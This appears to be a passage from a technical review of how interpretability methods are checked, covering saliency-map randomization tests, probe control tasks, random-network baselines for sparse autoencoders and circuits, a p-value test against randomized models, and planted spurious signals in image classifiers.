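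This result rules out the strongest reading of the 2018 paper, that Guided Backprop maps never depend on the model. It doesn't show that the method is useful on ordinary photographs. One artificial task can move the average in the formula far from zero, even if the maps for the original task are identical. Someone debugging an ordinary ImageNet classifier needs the maps for the original task to depend on the weights. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the differences by eye, from example maps. They acknowledge that their version of the test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to Guided Backprop, since both pass, and that the test may be too weak to be very useful.

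The result also depends on the kind of data, so the same method can fail on images and pass on text. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) tested Integrated Gradients with and without the final multiplication by the input. On photographs, the maps without the multiplication looked random once three layers had random weights, and their SSIM was about half that of the maps with it. On a language model that classifies sentences as positive or negative, both versions changed quickly, and the median similarity to the original explanation was close to zero. The model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the researchers added up the importance scores across the list. Positive and negative scores largely cancelled out, so multiplying by the input had little effect.

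The result also depends on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) tested four saliency methods on three networks that locate and name objects, and scored how much the maps changed on a sample of 15 images. All four methods got the same score on two of the networks, but on the third, Faster R-CNN, Guided Backprop did much worse than Integrated Gradients. One of the other networks, EfficientDet-D0, has no ReLUs, so Guided Backprop never sets negative values to zero and gives the same map as the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, randomizing the weights produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps, which raised their SSIM even though the pattern had shifted across the image.

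### Why noise gets the best score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem with the similarity measures themselves. For matching windows of two maps A and B, SSIM is

[(2μ<sub>A</sub>μ<sub>B</sub> + C₁) ÷ (μ<sub>A</sub>² + μ<sub>B</sub>² + C₁)] × [(2σ<sub>AB</sub> + C₂) ÷ (σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>² + C₂)]

Here μ is the average value in a window, σ² is the variance, σ<sub>AB</sub> is the covariance between the two windows, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. The left-hand fraction compares average brightness and cannot be larger than 1. The right-hand fraction compares patterns. If the maps are unrelated noise, their covariance is zero, so the size of the SSIM is at most

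C₂ ÷ (σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>² + C₂)

For maps with values between 0 and 1, C₂ is usually 0.0009. If each window has a variance of 0.05, the bound is 0.0009 ÷ 0.1009, or about 0.009. Binder and colleagues prove that, if negative covariances are excluded, the expected size of the SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. They prove similar results for rank correlation and for the squared difference between maps.

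Lower similarity counts as a better score on this test, so a program that outputs random speckle gets the best possible score. In the 2018 paper's scale check, for example, the average SSIM between gradient maps and noise was 0.0003. Noise can also help real methods. The gradient behaves much like noise in deep ReLU networks, so a gradient map may score well partly because it is noisy. The similarity score cannot separate the effect of noise from the effect of randomizing the weights.

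### What survives when only the top layers are random

Cascading randomization starts at the top layer, so trained layers remain beneath the random ones for most of the test. If φ is the trained lower part and g is the random upper part, the network computes g(φ(x)). When φ doesn't respond to a pixel, the network can't either, whatever the weights in g are, so a correct map should give that pixel no importance before or after randomization. Binder and colleagues kept the trained layers of the VGG-16 network up to layer 12 and randomized the rest. The maps from before and after randomization both highlighted faces, hats and the outline of a fish, and left lake surfaces and grass mostly blank.

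Large activations also tend to remain important. Suppose a neuron receives two groups of activations, and each activation in the large group is at least K times as big as any in the small group. The neuron's weights are random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. When the large group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the small group contributes more is at most

½ − (1/π) × arctan(K ÷ √(n<sub>small</sub>/n<sub>large</sub>))

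where each n is the number of activations in the group. If the groups are the same size and K is 10, this is about 3%. If the small group has nine times as many members, it is about 9%. The proof is for a single neuron, but the VGG-16 maps fit the same pattern.

Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged and add them to its output. Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, and found that its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes were still strongly correlated with the original scores. A saliency map that changed completely would have been misleading, because the network's output had changed so little.

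These arguments are a good reason not to demand large changes early in the cascade, but they don't explain why Guided Backprop maps still match the originals at the final step, when every layer is random. Yona and Greenfeld's argument about single-object images is the better defence at that step.

### The conflict with occlusion tests

An occlusion test changes the image rather than the network. Binder and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet images and replaced the 30 patches that each map rated highest with blurred copies. If those patches mattered most, the network's score for the class should drop quickly. Guided Backprop did substantially better on this test than Gradient, Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the neurons in each layer, working back to the pixels. The gradient methods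 had done better than Guided Backprop on the randomization test.

Binder and colleagues accept that occlusion is an imperfect standard, because partly blurred photographs are unusual inputs and different ways of hiding a patch give different results. Occlusion also doesn't directly test whether a map depends on the network. Blurring the most detailed parts of an object would probably lower almost any classifier's score, so a map that mostly traces edges could do well on the occlusion test. Guided Backprop could therefore be good at finding important patches in typical photographs without revealing much about what a particular network has learned.

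### Repairs to the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber et al., 2024) tried to fix several of these problems. It first compared randomizing layers from the top down and from the bottom up, which destroys the trained features before they reach the upper layers. In both orders, the networks' accuracy on ImageNet fell to chance as soon as one layer was random. The maps changed faster in the bottom-up order, and Guided Backprop maps, which had seemed almost unaffected in the top-down order, changed noticeably.

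To reduce the advantage of noisy methods, they averaged each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing it. This considerably raised the SSIM of gradient-based methods, making those methods look less sensitive to the weights, but barely affected Guided Backprop. The largest gap in SSIM between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. These figures suggest that the noise that averaging can remove accounts for only a small part of the gap.

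Another version drops the comparison between maps altogether. It measures how complex a map is with and without trained weights, and calculates

score = (H<sub>random</sub> − H<sub>trained</sub>) ÷ H<sub>trained</sub>

The researchers computed H by sorting a map's pixel values into 100 bins and taking the entropy, −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log p<sub>i</sub>, where p<sub>i</sub> is the share of pixels in bin i. The idea is that a map should become more disordered when the network is random. A program that outputs noise scores near zero because its maps are equally disordered whether or not the network is random.

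This version uses entropy, which depends on how many pixels fall into each bin but not on where those pixels are. If randomizing the weights moved every highlighted pixel to a different part of the image, the score would still be zero. In some settings, the measure also ranked GradCAM, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image) or a version of LRP slightly below random maps.

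Hedström and colleagues then measured whether each test's results stayed stable under minor disturbances and changed under severe ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the two repaired versions scored between 0.53 and 0.74. The repaired versions usually scored higher, but the difference was not always statistically significant. The choice of version also changed how the saliency methods ranked, and the entropy version placed Guided Backprop above the gradient methods.

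### What a pass or a failure supports

The critics accept the principle behind the 2018 test. A map that would look the same whatever the weights were can't show what a particular network has learned, so it can't help with debugging. It may still reveal something about the network's architecture, as Adebayo and colleagues note, because random networks already process images in characteristic ways. But failing the test only justifies rejecting a method as a debugging tool if its maps really are independent of the weights. A high similarity score can also result from ignoring the signs of the map's values, using an image with a single object, or leaving some trained layers in place.

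Passing is much weaker evidence, since random noise also passes. Binder and colleagues recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether the weights affect the map at all, and never to rank the methods that pass. That decision requires a threshold for how much change counts as an effect. The maps from all the methods that Hedström and colleagues tested changed to some degree, so without a threshold every method passes, including Guided Backprop. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting such methods, treats the weight and label tests as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be useless for a user's task.

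### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still routinely run the weight test when they introduce a new saliency method, and some read too much into a pass. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, randomized the layers of their own image classifier and found absolute rank correlations below 0.5. They took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model actually uses. The low correlations are a good result because they show that the map depends on the weights, but such a map can still highlight the wrong regions.

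Other papers have adopted parts of the criticism. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports results for top-down, bottom-up and independent randomization. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, uses the entropy version. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports similarity on 565 images after randomizing every convolutional and linear layer, which avoids the problem of leaving trained layers underneath. It also warns that similarity scores can be misleadingly high because some of the image's structure survives randomization.

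The choice of similarity measure can still change whether a method passes the test. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), a method called SplitLRP had a rank correlation of about 1.00 and a HOG similarity of about 0.99 after the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomized, which suggests that its maps hardly changed. Its SSIM, however, was only 0.45 to 0.56. The paper cites the objections to top-down randomization and uses the test only as a supplementary diagnostic.

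*qZACH-ViT* (2026) compares saliency maps from before and after full randomization on 28 images, using cosine similarity, rank correlation and the overlap between the top 10% of pixels in each map. Chance alone would give an overlap of about 0.10.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| qZACH-ViT's own maps | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |
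| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

The RISE maps hardly changed by cosine similarity, but they kept almost nothing of the original ranking by the other two measures. Cosine similarity is high whenever all the values in both maps are positive and roughly equal. For example, a two-pixel map with values 0.50 and 0.52 has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with one whose values are 0.52 and 0.50, although the two maps rank the pixels in opposite orders. Integrated Gradients has the lowest cosine similarity of the three methods, but its most important pixels overlap about twice as much as chance would predict.

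## Random-network and random-label controls for probes, autoencoders and circuits

Researchers can compare a probe's accuracy directly with that of the same probe on a null model, which is simpler than comparing two saliency maps. But a probe is itself trained. If it correctly labels 97% of words by part of speech, the network's activations may represent parts of speech, or the probe may have learned them from its own training examples.

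### Control tasks for probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave every distinct word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. If "cat" drew the tag for a past-tense verb, it counted as a past-tense verb in every sentence. No rule of grammar predicts such tags, so a probe can do well only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task and define

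selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They trained probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, using almost 40,000 sentences.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes have similar accuracy on the real tags. The 1,000-unit probe can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is little evidence of what ELMo represents. Cutting it to 10 units lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12 points on the random ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not help. At a typical setting, it lowered the 1,000-unit probe's selectivity to 4.1.

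The control task also changed how two layers of ELMo compared. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify individual words more easily from the first layer, which helps them predict both real and random tags.

### Random labels that a trained network makes easier

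Control tasks rest on the assumption that activations cannot help a probe predict random labels, so any success must come from the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this assumption on GPT-2 and a copy with random weights. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, it would be the same on both networks.

The paper compared two ordinary probes with a new method that trains a prefix of 200 artificial tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). The prefix steers GPT-2 into producing the tag, so the method needs no separate classifier.

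| Probe | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Random tags, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Hidden layers | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |

Every probe was less accurate on the random tags with a random network than with a trained one, probably because each random tag depends on the word and a trained network keeps words easy to tell apart. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe.

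Prompting ranks worst of the three probes by one kind of control and best by the other. It has the lowest selectivity (19.8, against 40.8 for the linear probe), but also the lowest accuracy on the random network, where it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.6%). Li and colleagues rely on the random-network result to conclude that prompting learns little by itself. But they also suggest that the prefix, which works through GPT-2's layers, may be unable to learn anything when those layers produce noise, which weakens their conclusion. On the trained network, prompting learned to get three quarters of random tags right. Low selectivity is therefore a useful warning that a probe could be getting its score by recognizing words, but selectivity does not measure only the probe's capacity.

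### Separating position from content

Researchers can design control labels around whichever shortcut they suspect. Mehrafarin and Konstas did this in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026) for language models that write out their reasoning before answering. They saved the activations at each token of the reasoning and copied them, one token at a time, into a second run where the model had to answer immediately. They then used a linear probe to predict from the saved activations whether a copy would make the second run answer correctly, as some did.

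They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. The average over 25 tasks was 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting position. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained the same kind of probe on two sets of control labels:

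- In the "origin" control, every position gets one random label, the same for all questions, so the probe can succeed only by reading the position. The average AUROC was 0.62 for Llama and 0.60 for Qwen.
- In the "within-position" control, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but the content of the activations no longer predicts success. The average AUROC was 0.55 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen.

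The within-position control shows how well the probe could do from position alone, which is not very well. The real probe scored higher on every task for both models, although on one task Qwen's probe was close to chance and scored only 0.04 higher than the control. But this shuffle also breaks the link between questions and success, so a probe that recognized easy questions would beat the control without detecting anything specific to a step in the reasoning. Shuffling labels among the activations from each question would test for that.

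### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Researchers often evaluate a sparse autoencoder by how well people or language models can describe its directions. In the automated version, a language model reads the passages that activate a direction most strongly and writes a description. A language model then uses the description to judge whether marked tokens in other passages activate the direction. If its judgments are accurate, the direction counts as interpretable.

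In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this procedure on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on five variants of each model.

| Variant | Layers | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Trained |
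| Re-randomized throughout | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Gaussian embeddings | Trained | New random numbers each time a token appears |

On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the trained network's interpretability scores overlapped with those of the three random networks. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations about equally well. With Gaussian embeddings, interpretability was close to chance.

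That last result shows that the scoring procedure can produce low scores, so the high scores elsewhere were not automatic. The scores also seem to depend heavily on regularities in the text. They stayed high in the re-randomized variants, which destroy the trained layers but still give each token a consistent representation, and dropped in the Gaussian variant, which keeps the trained layers but destroys the input.

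Trained and random networks do not always receive similar interpretability scores. The random variants of smaller Pythia models scored noticeably lower than those of large ones. Heap and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Bricken and others, in which the scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and work on chess models, in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language differs from chess because many meaningful concepts appear only rarely in text, which suits an autoencoder, while a useful chess concept may be common.

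They expected directions from random networks to be simpler, and tested this with a measure of how many different tokens activate a direction. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the direction's total activation that falls on token *i*, its token entropy is

−Σ p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>

A direction that activates only on "the" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that activates equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things than single words. In the random networks, entropy tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way.

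Token entropy therefore separates trained from random networks where the interpretability score does not. But it cannot replace that score, because the Gaussian variant had high entropy throughout even though its directions were almost impossible to describe. A convincing abstract feature would need to do well on both. Heap and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and do not claim that entropy measures abstractness directly.

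A simple calculation shows why a random network can yield interpretable directions. Suppose an input is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a long, mostly zero list of which features are present, and the columns of *D* are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random layer's weights *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. The directions have changed, but the same few features are still active, and an autoencoder can find them. Real layers also have nonlinear steps, but in simulations, small random networks with such steps preserved the sparse structure and sometimes appeared to add to it. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving this structure or adding to it matters more in transformers.

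### Recovering 3,200 planted features

An autoencoder trained on a real language model has no answer key. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made one by generating artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions:

x = Σ b<sub>i</sub> c<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>

Here f<sub>i</sub> is a planted direction, b<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and c<sub>i</sub> is its strength. About 20 features were present in each sample. The researchers gave each autoencoder 3,200 directions to learn and a target of 20 active at a time, so both settings matched the planted data. They compared each planted direction with the closest learned one by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

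They tested four autoencoder designs in two settings. In one, all the features were equally common. In the other, which is closer to real language models, a few features were common and most were rare.

| Design | Recovered, equally common features | Recovered, mostly rare features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

Explained variance, the share of variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces, barely reflected these failures. In the setting with mostly rare features, it was about 71% for all four designs. In the setting with equally common features, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance, although only 3 of the 3,200 planted directions had a learned counterpart with a similarity above 0.8.

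When most features were rare, the autoencoders recovered almost exclusively the most common ones. They could still reconstruct the data well, partly because of the feature frequencies Korznikov and colleagues chose. The most common 8% of features account for roughly 55% of all feature occurrences, so an autoencoder can reproduce much of the data while missing most of the features.

TopK succeeded when features were equally common, which shows that the task was possible even though the other designs failed. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter rule, which allows a fixed number of active directions in every sample and so leaves less room for alternative solutions. In the setting with mostly rare features, no design found the rarest ones, which appear about three times in a million samples, so the test does not show whether any method could.

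The planted features were also independent of one another, unlike concepts in language. On SynthSAEBench, an artificial test with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the planted directions. It had no such advantage on a real language model, where it was as hard to distinguish from partly random versions of itself as the other designs were from theirs.

### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

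Those partly random versions were the second half of the study. An autoencoder has an encoder, which decides when each direction is active, and a decoder, which holds the directions themselves. Korznikov and colleagues started from random values and prevented one part from learning:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions stay random.
- With a frozen encoder, the patterns that activate each direction stay random, apart from an adjustable threshold.
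- With a "soft-frozen" decoder, each direction may move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They trained these null models and ordinary autoencoders on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The table shows BatchTopK results from one layer of Gemma. Single-direction accuracy measures how well the best direction for a concept, such as positive sentiment, classifies text. The editing score measures how well an edit made through the autoencoder changes one fact, for instance making the model place Paris in Japan, without changing others, such as the language spoken there.

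| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Single-direction accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The autoencoder with a soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that random baselines match trained autoencoders, so good scores on the standard measures do not establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

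"Match" is too strong a word because the headline figures take the best baseline on each measure, and no single baseline performs comparably on all of them. Each autoencoder had three training runs. The fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, in 21 of 30 on single-direction accuracy and in 20 of 30 on editing. With so few runs, the remaining comparisons do not show that the versions are equal.

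The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. If a random starting direction *r* is perpendicular to a real feature *f*, as is nearly always the case in 2,304 dimensions, the direction 0.8*r* + 0.6*f* satisfies the constraint. It has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, while two random directions typically have about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has essentially no chance of having a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more with any starting direction. That rules out a close match, but the decoder can still learn a lot. When they tightened the constraint to 0.95, which limits the similarity in this example to about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and single-direction accuracy to 0.64. The scores are therefore rather insensitive to the constraint, although even the tighter version allows some learning.

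The frozen encoder is the better null model for interpretability because the interpretability score depends on when a direction activates. The encoder determines this, and both decoder baselines still train the encoder. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of directions still scored above 0.7. This is a worrying number of false positives, though the trained autoencoder scored much higher.

The single-direction test picks the best of the Gemma autoencoders' 73,728 directions for each concept, so some will fit by luck, as some voxels did in the dead salmon. Because autoencoders may represent a concept with a group of directions, Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test with the best five. The trained autoencoders beat the best frozen baseline by only 3% to 8%. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves, and recommend training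 all three baselines alongside any new design.

### Circuits and algorithms in random networks

A circuit is a part of a network that reproduces some behaviour by itself. Researchers usually study circuits to learn which algorithm the network follows, and they test a proposed algorithm by swapping activations between inputs. For example, the sentence "Anna and Tom met, and Tom gave a book to" should continue with "Anna". A plausible algorithm stores the repeated name and outputs the other one. If researchers copy in the activations that supposedly store the repeated name from a sentence where Anna is repeated, the answer should change to "Tom". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts.

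To make a swap, researchers need a map that translates activations into the algorithm's variables and back. Most studies use linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network fits any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. Roughly, different inputs must produce different activations, and every output must be reachable from some activations. A powerful enough map can then compute the answer itself and write back activations that produce it.

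This also happened in practice. With nonlinear maps, language models with random weights reached 100% accuracy at completing sentences with the right name. The smallest Pythia models, which cannot do the task, also fitted the algorithm. As with the 1,000-unit probe, researchers might have credited the network with a result that came from a flexible tool.

Sutter and colleagues note that linear maps avoid this problem but would miss any information that a network stores nonlinearly. Restricting the map can therefore lower the hit rate, and relaxing it can raise the false-alarm rate. They see no principled way to balance the two. However, they also found that simpler maps were enough to reach perfect accuracy as training progressed, so the complexity of the map may distinguish trained from random networks even where accuracy does not.

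In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check every possible explanation. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Two algorithms each reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100% at more than one location in the network. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, these exhaustive searches also found many incompatible explanations for random networks.

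Researchers can use a null model to identify explanations that also appear in random networks, but not to choose between rival explanations of a trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the behaviour, and so does one containing only B. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smaller one doesn't help. Researchers can rule out both by intervening on the units. If they set A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1 but the circuit containing only B outputs 0, so that circuit is wrong. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only A, which leaves the circuit with both units. In a large network, researchers do not know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

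### A p-value from randomized copies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes the same statistical test for all these methods. Researchers choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy or how faithfully a circuit reproduces the network's behaviour. They compute it for the trained network, then repeat the whole analysis on *B* null models. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed one) ÷ (B + 1)

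Suppose there are 99 randomized copies and three of them score at least as high as the trained network. Then

p = (1 + 3) ÷ (99 + 1) = 0.04

The added 1s count the trained network itself. If training made no difference, the trained network would have a 4% chance of being in the top four of the 100 networks. The smallest possible p-value with 99 copies is 0.01.

Repeating the analysis takes little compute for a linear probe but much more for an autoencoder, which has to be trained again on every copy. Korznikov and colleagues report 12 hours per autoencoder, so 99 copies would take one graphics processor about 50 days.

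*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied the test to probes on BERT, a language model, using 100 random copies of the model. For sentiment in film reviews, probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. Comparing the probes only with guessing would have made every layer look informative.

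### Choosing a null model

The p-value depends on what the null models preserve. Most of the null models in this table come from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The one that assigns a random label to each word is Hewitt and Liang's control task.

| Null model | What it preserves | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and input text | Did training contribute to the score? |
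| Random layers, trained embeddings | Learned information about single words | Do the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| One random block | The weights of every other block | Does the score depend on what this block learned? |
| Randomly rotated activations | All information that a linear probe can read | Does the finding depend on individual neurons? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | What the network learned early | Did later training contribute? |
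| Shuffled labels | The trained network | Do the activations predict the labels at all? |
| Random label for each word | The trained network and the identity of each word | Could the probe get its score by recognizing words? |

An unsuitable null model can make a test meaningless. A linear probe should do equally well on rotated activations, because it can rotate its weights to compensate. Failing to beat this null model is therefore not evidence against the probe. But a claim that one particular neuron detects French should fail after the rotation. The scale of the random weights can matter too. Heap and colleagues found that networks re-randomized to match the trained weights' variance resembled the trained network more closely than the step-0 networks did, which makes them a stricter comparison.

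A method can also score well on a random network because it has found something real. Random layers can preserve structure from their inputs, so a probe that finds parts of speech in a random network may be reading information that the activations do contain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about its own part-of-speech results, and Heap and colleagues allow that their autoencoders may faithfully describe the simple computation that a random network performs. In such cases, the control weakens the claim that the network learned to compute the property without weakening the claim that the activations contain it.

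*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of named places from the activations of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. The word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and they still explained about 38% after passing through random layers. Probes on the last layers of the trained network did significantly better than this, which is evidence that those layers had learned something about geography. But most of the 38% came from the embeddings, and a researcher who compared the probes only with guessing would have attributed it to the layers.

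## Planted shortcuts and trojans in image classifiers

To test whether a method would expose a particular fault, such as a classifier grading arthritis by reading a hospital's tag on the X-ray, researchers need a positive control with a planted fault. Comparing a trained network with a random one can only show whether the method responds to what the network learned.

### Planting a shortcut and checking that it took

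In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would alert an engineer who doesn't know what the fault is. They used X-rays of children's hands, X-rays of arthritic knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. They tied one of three signals to a single class: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. For example, in the hand X-rays, which a classifier sorts into five age groups, they pasted the tag onto images from the pre-puberty group.

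For their manipulation check, they took a signal tied to class *j* and defined

spurious score = P(the model predicts *j* with the signal added, given that it did not predict *j* without it)

If a model assigns 200 untagged X-rays to age groups other than pre-puberty, and adding the tag moves 180 of them to pre-puberty, its score is 0.9. The score excludes images the model had already assigned to pre-puberty, because they would probably stay there whether or not the tag had any effect.

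Adebayo and colleagues called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. Models in between fit neither label, so the experiment did not test partial reliance on a signal. The score is based only on predictions, so it does not depend on the explanations being tested.

### Three measures for saliency maps

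The ideal map for a spurious model highlights the signal and nothing else. Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM, the image-similarity index from the randomization tests, to compute three measures:

- Known-signal detection compares the spurious model's map of an image containing the signal with the ideal map. High is good.
- Cause for concern compares the spurious and normal models' maps of an image without the signal. High is bad, because an engineer looking at ordinary images would see nothing odd about the faulty model.
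- False alarm compares the two models' maps of an image with the signal. High is bad, because the normal model then looks as faulty as the spurious one.

A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the normal model's map with the ideal map for the spurious model. These are the results for the tag on bone-age X-rays:

| Method | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm | False alarm (against ideal map) |
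|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Guided Backprop has the best known-signal score and the worst score on everything else. Its maps hardly changed when researchers randomized the weights. A method that traces visible detail would produce this pattern of scores, because it would highlight a tag whether or not the model used it. Anyone who ran only the positive control would have picked Guided Backprop as the best tool.

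The other three methods have cause-for-concern scores of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity on Adebayo and colleagues' own scale. The two models' maps therefore differ even without the tag, but gradient maps are noisy, and the maps of two normal models trained from different random starts might differ just as much. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether the planted shortcut explains the low scores. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably reveals a tag that the engineer doesn't know about.

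All the methods were poor at detecting the blurred background. Known-signal scores were between 0.13 and 0.21 on the bone-age X-rays and didn't exceed 0.35 on any dataset. The false-alarm scores for blur were still around 0.5, but that doesn't mean the methods falsely reported blur. The spurious model's maps didn't pick out the background either, so the two models' maps could match because both missed it.

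A more basic limitation of saliency maps is that they can't highlight a shortcut that isn't in the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier trained on photographs of cows and sheep, with a red square in the corner of the sheep pictures. On test photographs without the square, the classifier often mistook sheep for cows. GradCAM could not show why, because the errors were caused by the square's absence. A method that traced one such error back to the pixels of an influential training image highlighted the square.

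### Whether people reject the faulty model

Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, and asked them to rate how likely they were to recommend each of a set of dog-breed classifiers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants saw only the predictions, while others also saw SmoothGrad maps, a list of influential training images, or results from TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user supplies. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other.

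| Median rating | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who were not warned did not conclusively reject the faulty models with any explanation method. SmoothGrad and TCAV each lowered the faulty model's median rating by one point without lowering the normal model's, but only to 3, the middle of the scale. Influential training images lowered both ratings, so they made people more cautious without helping them tell the models apart.

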